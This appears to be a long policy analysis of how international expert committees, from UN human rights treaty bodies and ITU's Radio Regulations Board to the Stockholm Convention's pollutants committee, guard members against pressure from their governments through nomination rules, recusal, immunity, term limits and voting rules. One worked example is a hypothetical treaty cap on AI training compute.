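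Since 2010, an official panel of experts has advised governments confidentially on whether their candidates for judge at the European Court of Human Rights are qualified. Under Article 22 of the European Convention on Human Rights, each state must also nominate three candidates for its one seat, and national parliamentarians in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe elect one of them. A government that wants a particular person on the court must therefore find two others it would accept. This requirement would work badly without the panel, because a government could nominate its favourite alongside two obviously weaker candidates.

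In UN elections, by contrast, no rule guarantees a real contest. By March 2026, states had put forward only 11 candidates for nine seats on the disability committee, a shortage that GQUAL's *2026 Elections for the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities* (2026) called "concerning". In a field that small, only two candidates can lose, so almost any nominee is likely to be elected. States filled all nine seats in a single round that June. The International Disability Alliance's *CRPD and human rights treaty bodies* welcomed progress on gender and regional balance but saw remaining problems with the range of disabilities among the members. Voting states could do little to widen that range if governments had not nominated people with a wider range of disabilities.

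Published criteria are common but usually too vague to exclude anyone. "Recognized competence" in human rights could describe a judge, a campaigner or a diplomat who defends their country's record in Geneva. In a handbook for treaty body experts, the UN (2015) urged states to make their nominations "fair, transparent, gender-balanced and competitive", but it had no means of making them do so. Three years later, Child Rights Connect found that most states called diversity important but few had specific criteria for achieving it.

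Numerical criteria are harder to evade. A presentation published by UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on trade law, describes how the International Criminal Court's member states elect its judges. The candidates must include at least six men and six women, at least three people from each region, and minimum numbers of specialists in criminal and international law. In the first four rounds, a state's ballot is valid only if it distributes its votes among these groups as required. This system pushes states towards a balanced bench, but it does not by itself make the bench more independent, because a government can still meet the quotas with a loyal official of the right sex, region and specialism.

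Limits on serving officials address independence directly, but the treaty bodies have tried only mild ones. Under the Human Rights Committee's guidelines, which the UN note reproduces, members should stay out of political bodies concerned with human rights and should not advise any government on a matter that might come before the committee. The guidelines cover members' conduct and do not stop a state from nominating an official. In 2012, more than a decade after adopting them, the committee had two serving officials and a member of parliament. The Addis Ababa guidelines, which are stricter about ties to the executive, came two months after the UN's count, so that count cannot show whether they had any effect.

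### The case for officials

A ban on officials would have excluded 31 of the 171 members in 2012, some of whom probably knew things that their colleagues did not. Treaty bodies spend much of their time examining governments' reports on themselves, and someone who has drafted such a report knows which office supplies the figures and how a ministry can describe a stalled reform as progress. An official may also have a better sense of what a poor country can afford to do, and so help the committee avoid recommendations that nobody will follow. In countries with few universities or independent organisations, many of the qualified people work for the state, so a ban could leave these countries with hardly anyone to nominate.

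States may trust a body more, and listen to it more readily, if they helped choose its members. A government that has voted for the members, and has seen its own nationals serve, cannot easily dismiss criticism as the opinion of outsiders. If independent recruiters chose everyone, some governments might stop sending reports or refuse to join the treaty. This argument is plausible, but Carraro found that the committees lose credibility when differences in members' expertise and independence become apparent, because people expect these bodies to be technical and apolitical. One of her interviewees wanted states to choose experts on merit "first and foremost" for that reason.

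Former officials have working knowledge of government but no longer take orders from a minister, so retirement or resignation is a reasonable condition of membership. The UN counted 11 retired diplomats and officials in 2012, so states were already willing to nominate them. The condition would not end suspicion, since Fathalla was also a former ambassador, and it would not address members who hope to return to government. It would also be hard on small countries if it meant giving up one of their few specialists. They might accept a rule that lets several states share a nominee, as the Nordic and Baltic countries do in Montreal, more readily than a ban on serving officials.

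## Rules that are meant to protect experts after appointment

States are unlikely to stop nominating officials, or people who hope to become officials, so treaty bodies rely on rules of conduct to keep members independent after appointment. The human rights committees have the Addis Ababa guidelines, which eight of the ten committees had endorsed by March 2015, according to the United Nations' *Handbook for Human Rights Treaty Body Members* (2015). The committees on racial discrimination and on economic, social and cultural rights had not. The rules of procedure of the Subcommittee on Prevention of Torture, which Atlas of Torture reproduces, require its members to follow the guidelines.

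The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates the use of radio frequencies, protects its experts by treaty. Its Radio Regulations Board has at most 12 part-time members. They approve the detailed rules for registering each country's frequencies and consider cases that those rules cannot resolve. Under Article 14 of the ITU constitution, they serve as "custodians of an international public trust" and not as representatives of a state or region.

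### Declarations and the ban on instructions

New members of the human rights committees make a solemn declaration. Members of the Human Rights Committee promise to act "impartially and conscientiously", and the guidelines treat the declaration as a commitment to independence too. A member who wants to resist pressure from a ministry can point to this public promise. But the declaration does little to stop a member who is willing to comply, because the guidelines set no penalty and the exchange is private.

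The ban on instructions has the same weakness, but ITU's version covers more people. The guidelines also declare that no state may put pressure on members, but unlike the ITU constitution, they do not bind governments. The constitution forbids Board members to take instructions from any government, organisation or person. It also forbids states, and the companies and other organisations that take part in ITU's work, from trying to influence Board members, so a ministry that gives a member orders breaks the treaty even if the member refuses.

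In 1990 the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination said it was alarmed that governments and others tended to put pressure on its experts, especially the country rapporteurs, who lead the review of a particular state.

On these committees, as in Montreal, a member may know what her government wants without being told, and the government can reward her without ever having given her an order. UN regulations of 2002 forbid experts from accepting honours, gifts or payment from a government for their UN work. They do not stop a government from promoting an expert two years later, and such a promotion may have nothing to do with the committee.

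### Outside jobs and disclosure

Under the guidelines, members must avoid any activity that a "reasonable observer" would consider incompatible with independence, even if it has no effect on their judgment. The guidelines do not list forbidden jobs. The test clearly covers a minister's political adviser, but it is harder to apply to an engineer in a public agency or a professor at a state university. The guidelines also cover decision-making positions in companies, universities and civil society organisations.

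These rules are surprisingly lenient about consultancy. A member may advise a state on its report to her own committee if she takes "all necessary measures" to avoid a conflict of interest, although her colleagues will then judge a document she helped prepare. The Human Rights Committee's older guidelines tell members not to give such advice at all.

ITU has more reason to tolerate outside jobs. Its constitution requires Board members to have practical experience in assigning and using radio frequencies, which people mostly get by working for national regulators and telecommunications companies. The CV of Botswana's 2026 candidate, the engineer Basebi Mosinyi, lists an e-mail address at the national regulator in ITU's *Candidacy for the Post of Member of the Radio Regulations Board (RRB)* (2026). The constitution bars ITU's staff and elected officials, such as its Secretary-General, from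 having a financial interest in any telecommunications business, but Article 14 has no such rule for Board members.

Where a body allows outside jobs, disclosure at least lets colleagues take them into account. Under the Addis Ababa guidelines, a member who thinks she may have a conflict of interest must promptly tell the chair. Relevant factors include past employment, family ties and place of residence. Members with several nationalities must report them without being asked. But the process mostly depends on the member's own view of whether she has a conflict, and the guidelines do not require regular written declarations like those that experts on the pollutants committee sign ("How voting rules limit or magnify national bias").

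Governments often invite committee members to visit before a review, and the UN human rights office warns that others may see this as an attempt to influence the outcome. The office will not pay for or organise the trip, and it asks the member to tell colleagues about any costs or fees the state covered. Members may still go, and disclosure alerts the committee to a possible bias without removing it.

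### Recusal from home-country matters

Recusal is more effective because it does not depend on the member's honesty about her motives. When a committee reviews her country's report, she may watch the public meetings but not take part in them, and she must stay out of the private meetings, including those at which the committee drafts its conclusions. She must also stay out when the committee examines a complaint against her country.

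The rules also protect the Committee against Torture's informants. The committee excludes nationals and employees of the state under review from its private meetings with non-governmental organisations. Activists might otherwise fear that their criticism would reach that state's government.

Under ITU's shorter rule, a Board member must "refrain from intervening in decisions directly concerning the member's own administration". "Administration" means the government department or agency responsible for telecommunications. If a country misses the deadline for bringing its reserved satellite frequencies into use and asks the Board for more time, the member from that country must keep out of the decision. But Article 14 does not require her to leave the room, so she may hear which colleagues have doubts.

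The word "directly" leaves a larger gap in the recusal rule. If a neighbouring country makes the same request, refusing it would help a satellite company in the member's own country that wants those frequencies. The member may apparently still take part, because the decision directly concerns only the neighbour. She must still act as a custodian of an international trust, but colleagues would find a breach of that duty much harder to prove than a breach of the recusal rule.

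Recusal works only when a decision concerns one country or a few. If a body sets a general rule, such as a noise limit for all airliners, every member's country has a stake, so recusal would leave nobody to decide. ITU handles this by letting governments comment on the Board's draft rules and sending continuing disagreements to the next world radiocommunication conference, where states decide. Recusal also does not stop the remaining members from going easy on an absent colleague's country, so the Committee against Torture can have this rule and still be less critical of the home countries of its long-serving members ("Measured favouritism toward home countries and allies").

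### Pay

Members of the human rights committees spend three to 12 weeks a year in sessions and also work between them. Since the UN pays them only an allowance, they need savings or an employer who tolerates long absences. A ministry or university can keep paying a member's salary, but a lawyer in private practice may lose clients. This may help explain why officials and academics held almost half of the committees' seats in 2012.

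The UN's ban on government payment for committee work does not cover the salary from a member's ordinary job. A government that employs a member can therefore put pressure on her without offering a bribe. It can refuse her leave, send her to a remote office or promote somebody else, and find an administrative reason for each decision.

Members of the ICAO Air Navigation Commission are more exposed to pressure from their nominating states, because they spend more weeks in meetings and depend on those states for their expenses. Even if a state has no legal right to dismiss its nominee, it could probably end her service by no longer paying her expenses.

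A salary from the international body would free members from this dependence but could create another, because a member who gives up her career for a well-paid post has a lot to lose if her government does not renominate her. Pay therefore protects independence best when members cannot be renominated. States would also have to fund the salaries, and they benefit from the present arrangement. A cheaper option is for the body to reimburse employers for the weeks a member is away, if they guarantee her leave and her job.

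### Removal and replacement

The guidelines leave the rules for removing members during a term to the treaties. Under Article 33 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a member of the Human Rights Committee loses her seat only if all the other members agree that she has stopped carrying out her functions, and her government has no part in the decision.

A government can still press its expert to resign, and under most of the human rights treaties it would then choose her successor for the rest of the term. Four committees must approve the replacement themselves. For three other bodies, including the Committee against Torture, the replacement is approved unless at least half of the states parties object within six weeks. A government that forces out an independent-minded member can therefore usually replace her with a more obedient one.

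The Human Rights Committee has better protection, because when a member leaves, states elect a replacement unless less than six months of the term remained. A government that drives out its own national may lose the seat to another country. Other treaty bodies could adopt this rule with few drawbacks, though amending the treaties would be slow.

### Immunity and its limits

Members of the human rights committees are legally UN "experts on mission" under Section 22 of the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations. They are immune from arrest during their missions, and their papers are inviolable. Nobody may take them to court over what they say or do in their official work, even after they leave the post. This immunity exists for the UN's benefit, so the Secretary-General can waive it if it would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the organisation.

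The International Court of Justice has interpreted Section 22 in two advisory opinions, both about special rapporteurs, who are individual experts assigned to report on a subject.

Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian nominated by his own government, was a member of the Sub-Commission on Prevention of Discrimination and Protection of Minorities, a group of experts under the UN Commission on Human Rights. In 1985 the Sub-Commission asked him to write a report on human rights and youth. He did not appear at its session in August 1987, and Romania reported that he had had a heart attack. He later wrote that the authorities had forced him to retire from his government posts and refused him permission to travel. He also said that a commission from the foreign ministry had asked him to give up the report "voluntarily" (United Nations, 1989). UN telegrams did not reach him, and the UN's office in Bucharest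 could not find him.

The UN's Economic and Social Council asked the Court in May 1989 whether Section 22 applied to Mazilu, but not whether Romania had violated his immunity. Romania had accepted the convention with a reservation against the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, and it argued that the Court could not give an opinion without its consent. It also argued that a rapporteur had immunity only from the moment he left on an official journey. On that view, a government could keep a rapporteur from gaining immunity by stopping him from leaving.

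On 15 December 1989, in *Applicability of Article VI, Section 22, of the Convention*, the International Court of Justice rejected both arguments. An expert has immunity throughout the mission, whether or not he travels, and can invoke it against his own country unless that country has made a valid reservation to Section 22. Mazilu was still a special rapporteur, so the section applied to him.

The opinion was not binding, and Romania's communist government fell a week after the Court gave it. Mazilu briefly became one of the leaders of the new government before resigning in January 1990. His report had already reached the UN in the summer of 1989, without official help. The case established a useful principle, but it is poor evidence that the principle could have protected him from a government determined to silence him.

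Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer, was the special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers. In November 1995 the magazine *International Commercial Litigation* published an interview in which he discussed the Malaysian courts. Companies sued him in those courts for defamation, claiming more than $100 million in damages. The UN Secretary-General found that he had spoken in his official capacity, but the lawsuits continued.

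In August 1998 the Economic and Social Council asked the International Court of Justice whether Section 22 applied and what Malaysia's legal obligations were, a broader question than it had asked in Mazilu's case. In *Immunity from Legal Process* (1999), the Court advised by 14 votes to one that Cumaraswamy was immune from legal process for what he said in the interview. It also held that Malaysia should have told its courts about the Secretary-General's finding, and that the courts should have decided the question of immunity at the start. Malaysia had to ensure that he bore none of the costs.

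Malaysia had made no reservation like Romania's, so under the convention it had to accept the opinion as decisive. In 2000 a Malaysian court recognised his immunity in one of the lawsuits, and he remained special rapporteur until 2003. The protection worked, but only after he had spent years defending himself over a magazine interview. An expert with less support from the UN might have stopped giving interviews.

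Together, the opinions give committee members a strong defence against lawsuits over their official work, but less protection against losing a job. Romania retired Mazilu from his government posts, supposedly on health grounds, and the Court did not decide whether that was lawful.

### The sanctions on Francesca Albanese

A foreign government can also put pressure on an expert, and the sanctions on Francesca Albanese have tested how well US law protects her. Albanese, an Italian lawyer, is the UN special rapporteur on the occupied Palestinian territories. She was never a member of a treaty committee, but both roles carry the status of expert on mission. In July 2025 the US government put her on a sanctions list, citing her work with the International Criminal Court on possible prosecutions of Americans and Israelis. The listing freezes her assets in the United States and bars Americans from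 doing business with her. Foreign banks often avoid people on the list too.

On 13 May 2026 a US federal judge ruled that the sanctions on Francesca Albanese violated her right to free expression, and the government had to take her off the list. An appeals court then suspended the ruling, and the Treasury restored the sanctions on 27 May, according to Andrew Firmin's *Trump Administration Weaponises Sanctions Against Human Rights* (2026). Israel National News' *US appeals court reinstates sanctions on anti-Israel UN envoy Francesca Albanese* (2026) reports that in June the appeals court allowed the sanctions to continue while her family's lawsuit proceeds.

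That November, a judge in a separate case over sanctions connected with the International Criminal Court extended free speech protection to all Americans. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued, as Hurowitz explains in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine* (2026). The decision does not obviously help Albanese, who is not American, so she probably remains under sanctions.

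The May ruling relied on Albanese's right to free expression, not on her status as a UN expert. Section 22 promises experts whatever immunities they need to work independently, so the UN can argue that it covers sanctions. But its specific guarantees concern arrest, lawsuits, papers and baggage, and a government can make an expert's life very difficult without violating any of them. Rules about nomination, home-country recusal and reappointment would not have helped Albanese either, because the pressure came from a country other than her own.

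### Reappointment and the judicial trilemma

Immunity also does not protect a member from losing the next nomination. In 2017, the legal scholar Jeffrey Dunoff and the political scientist Mark Pollack, drawing partly on interviews with current and former judges, described this problem in international courts as a "judicial trilemma", in which a court can fully have at most two of independence, accountability and transparency. Independence means that judges can decide cases on the facts and the law, accountability means that states can check judges' power, mainly by deciding whether to reappoint them, and transparency means that outsiders can find out how each judge voted.

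To punish a judge, a government needs to know how she voted and have the power to act on it. If votes are public and terms are renewable, it can see that she ruled against it and refuse to support her for another term. A judge who wants to stay can foresee this. Secret votes keep the government from knowing how she ruled, and non-renewable terms remove its power to punish her. The table applies this argument to the four courts that Dunoff and Pollack studied.

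| Court | Length of term | Renewable | Individual positions | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court of Justice of the European Union | 6 years | Yes | Secret | Transparency |
| World Trade Organization (WTO) Appellate Body | 4 years | Once | Dissents rare and unsigned | Transparency |
| International Court of Justice | 9 years | Yes | Public | Some independence |
| European Court of Human Rights, since 2010 | 9 years | No | Public | Accountability |

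Dunoff and Pollack argued that judges face a structural threat when their terms are renewable and their votes are public, and that judges recognise this threat and try to counter it. They did not claim that every judge in this position gives in to pressure. Some founders of the European court foresaw the threat. During negotiations in the early 1950s, the Belgian delegate, Fernand Muûls, objected that six-year renewable terms would leave judges at the mercy of ministers, but he did not win the longer term he wanted.

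Secrecy has provided only imperfect protection. In 2016 the United States blocked a second term for Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the WTO Appellate Body, because of decisions by panels on which he had sat. Opinions were unsigned, but the names of the panel members were public. *Shaping the Bench*, a *Journal of Politics* article on the Court of Justice of the European Union, found that secret voting did not stop governments from replacing judges for ideological reasons. It also found that most judges kept their posts, partly because governments valued influential judges and inferred their influence from the positions that colleagues had given them. Renewable terms may therefore threaten independence less than the trilemma suggests.

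Other critics objected to the framework itself. Gráinne de Búrca's *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* (2017) summarises a reply by Gleider Hernández, who considered the trilemma too American in outlook and wanted to add the court's collective authority as a fourth value. Collective authority matters to committees too. When Ahmed Fathalla publicly contradicted parts of a document that the Human Rights Committee was adopting, he made his position known but weakened the committee's authority.

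### From courts to technical committees

The trilemma applies to technical committees, but governments have more ways to get and use information than they do with courts. Judges deliberate in private, whereas observers and government officials often attend technical meetings. Even if a committee decides by consensus and publishes no individual votes, as many do, a ministry can ask someone who attended how its nominee argued. The public learns much less. Such a committee can therefore lose both the public benefit of transparency and the protection that secrecy gives its members.

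Reappointment also matters less to a part-time expert than to a full-time judge, who loses a salary and a prestigious position if not reappointed. An engineer who leaves the Radio Regulations Board can continue in her ordinary job, but if she works for the national regulator, the government controls that job throughout her term. Non-renewable terms would remove her incentive to please the government to get reappointed, but not the larger incentive to please it to protect her job.

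States can hold technical committees accountable more easily than international courts. They rarely have a quick way to overturn a court's judgment, so deciding whether to reappoint judges is one of the few checks they have. The ICAO Council, by contrast, can reject a recommendation from the Air Navigation Commission without removing anyone. States that keep the final decision can therefore more easily give up the power to punish individual experts. This argument is weaker for a body that makes binding decisions itself.

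### One long term or several short ones

The best evidence on terms of office comes from the European Court of Human Rights, which in 2010 replaced renewable six-year terms with single nine-year terms. Each member state has one judge, who sits in cases against that state, so researchers could compare how judges treated their own governments before and after the change. *(Non)Renewable Terms and Judicial Independence in the European Court of Human Rights* (Stiansen, 2022) found that ending reappointment "significantly reduced judges' tendency to favor their nominating states".

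This result helps separate two explanations. Governments may choose judges who already sympathise with them, or judges may favour their governments to keep their posts. If selection explained all the favouritism, ending reappointment should have made no difference. Molbæk-Steensig and Quemy (2023), in *Judicial independence and impartiality*, also found that judges on non-renewable terms wrote more opinions criticising the states that appointed them and fewer defending them.

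The effect would probably be smaller in the human rights committees, because members already withdraw from cases against their own countries. It could be larger in a body that sets general rules, where nobody withdraws and each member can quietly help her government. The reform also lengthened terms, so some of the change may have come from judges having more years before they needed another job.

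Short renewable terms still have advantages. States can replace a member who is lazy or whose knowledge is out of date, which matters in a fast-changing field, and they can reappoint a good member to keep her experience. With a single nine-year term, states may have to keep a poor choice until the term ends, and a busy specialist may refuse to commit for so long.

A common compromise is to allow one renewal, as the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change does with its four-year terms. Members then have to worry about reappointment only during their first term, and only if their own government decides on it. If an independent panel decided instead, the body could remove weak members without giving each government control over its own nominee, though the panel would need some way to judge members' work.

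For a technical body whose decisions can seriously harm a country's interests, a single term of about six years seems safer than two or three short ones. It gives a new member time to learn the work and removes the government's power to withhold another term. It gives the least protection to an official on leave from a ministry, who will need a job there when the term ends. The treaty could require her government to return her to a post of the same rank and pay, so that she would at least not lose her earlier career over an unpopular decision.

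## How voting rules limit or magnify national bias

Even with long terms and secure jobs, some members would still favour their own governments. The harm a biased member can do depends partly on how the committee combines its members' judgments, and a worked example shows how large the differences between methods are.

### Fifteen estimates of one number

Suppose a treaty caps the computation used to train an AI model at 10²⁵ FLOP. Fifteen reviewers estimate the algorithmic efficiency gain, the factor by which the cap must fall each year to keep covering models of the same capability. The true factor is 3.0, but honest estimates run from 2.3 to 3.7 in steps of 0.1 because the evidence is incomplete. The median (the eighth estimate in order of size) and the mean are both 3.0.

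Four of the 15 reviewers want to protect developers in their home countries. They believe the factor is 2.3, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.7 respectively, but each reports 1.0, which would mean no cut. This example assumes that nobody can report less than 1.0, that all the reviewers submit their figures at the same time, and that the four do not influence anyone else's estimate.

The mean falls to 2.47, because the estimates now add up to 37 instead of 45. The median falls only to 2.7. It depends on how many reports lie on each side of it, so it would still be 2.7 if the four had reported 2.0.

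The committee might instead vote on a proposed cut. Assume each reviewer supports any cut up to the factor she reported and opposes anything larger. If ten of the 15 must agree, the largest cut that can pass is a factor of 2.8 when everyone is honest and 2.5 when the four report 1.0. Under consensus, the largest is 2.3 when everyone is honest, because the reviewer with the lowest estimate would oppose anything larger. If even one reviewer reports 1.0, no cut can pass by consensus.

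If the same factor g applies for two years, the cap becomes 10²⁵/g². The table shows the results.

| Rule | Factor if all are honest | Factor if four report 1.0 | Cap after two years if all are honest | Cap after two years if four report 1.0 | Biased reviewers needed to prevent any cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.11 × 10²⁴ | 1.37 × 10²⁴ | 8 |
| Mean | 3.0 | 2.47 | 1.11 × 10²⁴ | 1.64 × 10²⁴ | 15 |
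| Ten of 15 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.28 × 10²⁴ | 1.60 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Consensus | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.89 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 1 |

With four biased reviewers, the median sets the computation cap 23% above the correct level of 1.11 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the ten-vote rule sets it 44% above, and the mean sets it 48% above. The ten-vote rule would set the cap 15% too high even if every reviewer were honest. Consensus sets it 70% too high without any bias, and one biased reviewer can leave it at nine times the correct level.

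It takes all 15 reviewers to hold the mean at 1.0, but a single reviewer can raise it a lot. If the reviewer who thinks the right value is 3.0 wanted a very strict cap and reported 18, the mean would rise to 4.0 but the median only to 3.1.

The effect also depends on which reviewers are biased. The median would have fallen to 2.6 if the four biased reviewers had been those with the highest honest estimates, but it would have stayed at 3.0 if they had been those with the lowest, because their honest estimates were already below the median.

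### Opposed biases, shared biases and deadlock

Biases can cancel out. If two of the four reported 1.0 and the other two reported 5.0, the median and the mean would both be 3.0 again. The ten-vote rule would give 2.7, slightly less than with honest reviewers. Consensus would still produce no cut, because the two who want a strict cap cannot offset the two who object to any cap.

Committee members from rival countries are less likely to have opposed biases when the issue is a compute cap. Few countries have developers who train models near such a limit, and the governments of those countries may all prefer a loose one. Eight nominees who lean the same way control the median completely. Honest reviewers can also share an error, for example if they all rely on published methods while companies keep better ones secret. If every estimate were 0.5 too low, the median and the mean would both be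 2.5, and no voting rule would correct the mistake.

So far the old cap has stayed in force whenever the reviewers could not agree, so anyone who wants a loose cap only has to prevent a decision. Suppose instead that the treaty divides the cap by 3.0 every year unless ten reviewers agree on another factor. Blocking no longer helps the four biased reviewers, who now need six colleagues to support a smaller cut. Only five others put the factor below 3.0, so the group has nine votes and the automatic cut takes effect. If one of the reviewers who honestly believe in a factor of 3.0 or more became biased too, the group would have the ten votes it needs for a smaller cut.

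An automatic cut also gives power to members who want a strict cap. If progress slowed and the true factor fell to 2.0, the cap after two years should be 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the automatic rule would set it at less than half that. If changes require consensus, one reviewer could block the correction. Which bias a blocking rule magnifies therefore depends on the default.

### The pollutants committee and its rules

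The Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee is a partial test of this reasoning. Its 31 government-designated experts judge evidence about chemicals and do not average numbers, but they have a written two-thirds voting rule and a strong habit of consensus. The default also favours inaction, because a new chemical stays outside the Stockholm Convention unless the committee recommends it.

The *Summary report, 23–27 September 2024* (2024) from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental negotiations, outlines the committee's three-stage review of each nominated chemical. First, members screen the chemical for whether it persists in the environment, builds up in living things, travels long distances and causes harm. Second, they prepare a risk profile to decide whether its long-range transport is likely to do enough damage to warrant global action. Third, they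 prepare a risk management evaluation, which covers possible controls, their social and economic effects, and alternatives. The committee then recommends whether and how to list the chemical, and the conference of the parties decides.

Article 19 of the Stockholm Convention requires the POPs Review Committee to make every effort to reach consensus, but if that fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. If all 31 members voted, a proposal would need 21 votes, so 11 opponents could block it. No region could do so alone, because the largest two, Africa and Asia-Pacific, have eight seats each.

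Members must declare any interest that could create a real, potential or apparent conflict. But the Stockholm Convention gives governments the main responsibility for enforcing this rule, and members submit their declarations to the convention's secretariat through the governments that chose them. The secretariat keeps the declarations and can share them with the conference and its subsidiary bodies. This process could identify a chemist who advises a pesticide company, but it is much less likely to identify a conflict that the government itself created.

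In 2008 the committee decided to discuss conflicts of interest in a closed session before each meeting. Campaigners wanted the declarations to be public, and Ecuador proposed listing examples such as research grants from industry. The committee adopted its procedure without either change. At the first closed session, in 2009, members found no conflicts.

A year later, Colombia's member asked whether belonging to a government was itself a conflict of interest. The convention's legal adviser, Masa Nagai, replied that the conference appoints the members, who are accountable to it and not to their governments, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–15 October 2010* (2010). The chair explained that a member with a conflict over a chemical could follow the discussion as an observer but not take part in the decision.

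Members have not always described their role as Nagai did. In 2008, India's member answered the suggestion that he was an interested party by saying he represented the environment ministry, not industry. In 2024, Sierra Leone's member, Bondi Nyuma Gevao, said he represented 52 countries. He wanted an exemption for using a pesticide on maize and was still waiting for details from his ministry. Neither man spoke as someone accountable only to the conference, although asking a ministry for data is different from taking its orders.

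### The votes on endosulfan

The committee reached its first nine recommendations by consensus, and most concerned chemicals that were already largely out of use. Endosulfan, an insecticide, was still widely used. India was the world's largest producer, so its government had a clear stake when the European Union proposed listing the chemical.

The committee screened endosulfan in October 2008. India's member objected that the evidence came from one region and relied too heavily on models, and China's member doubted that the chemical built up in living things or travelled far. The chair, Reiner Arndt of Germany, proposed postponing the decision for a year. Sweden's member, supported by 12 others, called for a vote instead. India's member argued that the rules of procedure required consensus on matters of substance, but Nagai advised that the convention overrode them. The Earth Negotiations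 Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 October 2008* (2008) lists 21 members in favour and three abstentions, while the members from India and China refused to vote.

The other two stages also ended in votes. IISD's *Briefing Note on the 5th Meeting of the POPRC* (2009) covers the second. The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) also publishes the Bulletin. India's member had walked out of the group drafting the text because he felt it was ignoring his information. The others then wrote his conclusion into the draft as an alternative. Arndt offered to adopt the profile while collecting more data on toxicity, and eventually noted that one member was blocking consensus.

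| Meeting | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Does endosulfan pass the screening? | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| 2009 | Should the committee vote? | 20 | 4 | 2 |
| 2009 | Should it adopt the risk profile and move on? | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| 2010 | Should the committee vote? | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| 2010 | Should it recommend elimination, with exemptions? | 24 | 0 | 5 |

Pesticide Action Network, which campaigned for a ban, identified India as the one vote against in 2009. The Hindu reported that India did not take part in the final vote in 2010 and that only four members abstained, so the official count of five abstentions probably includes India.

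By 2010 India had a new member, who maintained her predecessor's position. She asked the committee to circulate the earlier dissent and to stop considering endosulfan until it had dealt with India's concerns. Two independent scientists could agree on the evidence, but they would be less likely to pursue the same procedural complaint, which India had also raised at the 2009 conference, so the position was probably the government's. Because the committee could decide by a two-thirds majority, India's objections did not stop or delay the review, and endosulfan passed one stage at each annual meeting from 2008 to 2010.

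India had more success in the chemical review committee of the Rotterdam Convention, a related treaty on trade in hazardous chemicals. In March 2009, 28 of the committee's 29 members favoured listing endosulfan and only India opposed it, according to Down To Earth's *India scuttles curb on endosulfan* (2009). That one objection stopped the listing. The Rotterdam Convention also allows a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, so the two committees had the same rule but differed in their willingness to use it.

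Members of the pollutants committee were reluctant to vote even when they knew they would win. In 2010, seven more members supported a recommendation than had supported voting on it. This may be partly because a vote reveals a member's position to her government. In 2008, Sierra Leone's member proposed that future votes be secret. China supported the proposal, and the Czech Republic and Chad opposed it.

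The votes did not lead governments to reject the committee's advice. The Hindu reported that the conference listed endosulfan after considering the committee's work, with exemptions for pests on crops including tea, rice and wheat. Pesticide Action Network called the exemptions a compromise needed to win India's agreement. India thus got concessions from the conference, a political body where it was openly entitled to bargain.

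A two-thirds rule cannot settle a question when opinion is more evenly divided. At the 2009 meeting, the committee also considered short-chained chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals. In an informal show of hands on how to proceed, 12 members supported the chair's proposal, nine opposed it and eight were undecided or unwilling to take a side. The committee put off its decision and did not recommend listing these chemicals until its twelfth meeting, about ten years after it first took them up.

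### The 21st meeting

By 2025 the committee had returned to consensus. Its 21st meeting, in Rome, had only one draft risk profile to consider, on brominated dioxins and furans. These highly toxic by-products form when people burn waste, recycle plastic or make certain flame retardants. The convention already covers the closely related chlorinated dioxins, and several participants noted that most of the control measures would be the same, so they expected an easy decision.

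Andreas Buser, the Swiss member, had drafted the profile, and Switzerland had proposed the listing, according to *Experts defer decision on new dioxins*, a statement by the BRS Conventions' secretariat. He acknowledged that the data were fragmented. Up to 4,200 variants are theoretically possible, and for many of them the profile inferred toxicity from similar chemicals. But under the convention, a lack of full scientific certainty must not stop a proposal from proceeding, and the variants with more bromine or chlorine clearly met the criterion for persistence.

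China's member, Xuezhi Xiao, called the evidence too weak, especially on whether long-range transport caused the harm to people, and said the burden of proof lay with those who wanted to proceed. India's member, Amit Raj, cited studies that described how little scientists knew about the chemicals. The chair, Peter Dawson of New Zealand, ruled that the committee could not discuss the studies because members had not had a chance to review them. Hassan Azhar of the Maldives also objected. Zambia's member, Nosiku Munyinda, replied that the objectors could not supply evidence against the profile, and Finland's Timo Seppälä pointed out that harm to either people or the environment was enough.

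Dawson suggested adopting the profile and collecting more information afterwards, much as the committee had done with endosulfan in 2009. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025) names 15 members who supported this:

- Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Guyana and Suriname
- Armenia, Czechia and Poland
- Belgium, Canada, Finland and Switzerland
- Eswatini and Zambia
- Japan

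Raj asked how the committee could adopt something without consensus. Xiao opposed voting, and even objected to choosing between options because that might look like a vote. Dawson then proposed putting off the decision for a year, and the committee agreed.

A vote would probably have succeeded. Fifteen members were in favour and three against, and the Bulletin does not give the positions of the other 12 on Dawson's proposal. If only votes for or against had counted, the profile could have passed with four more votes against and no more in favour. In 2008, however, Arndt counted members who abstained as present and voting. By that method, if all 30 members at the meeting had taken part, the profile would have needed 20 votes, five more than its declared supporters.

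National interest is harder to identify here than with endosulfan. Nobody makes these chemicals to sell, which is also one reason few people study them. Some participants suspected that the objectors were really worried about future limits on brominated flame retardants in plastics. But Xiao's doubts about causation were also a scientific argument, and a Dutch member with no recorded objection to the profile had questioned some of the same evidence. An observer from China made points similar to Xiao's, which could mean that they had coordinated or that both had relied on the same advice at home.

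The delay was harmful if the chemicals are as dangerous as most members believed. For the first time since 2009, the next conference would have no new pollutants to consider. IPEN, a network of groups that campaign against toxic chemicals, complained that people would remain at risk in the meantime. Some participants also worried that the committee had set a standard it could rarely meet; one member could recall only one pollutant with conclusive evidence that long-range transport had caused harm. The committee was due to consider a revised profile in September 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *22nd Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee*.

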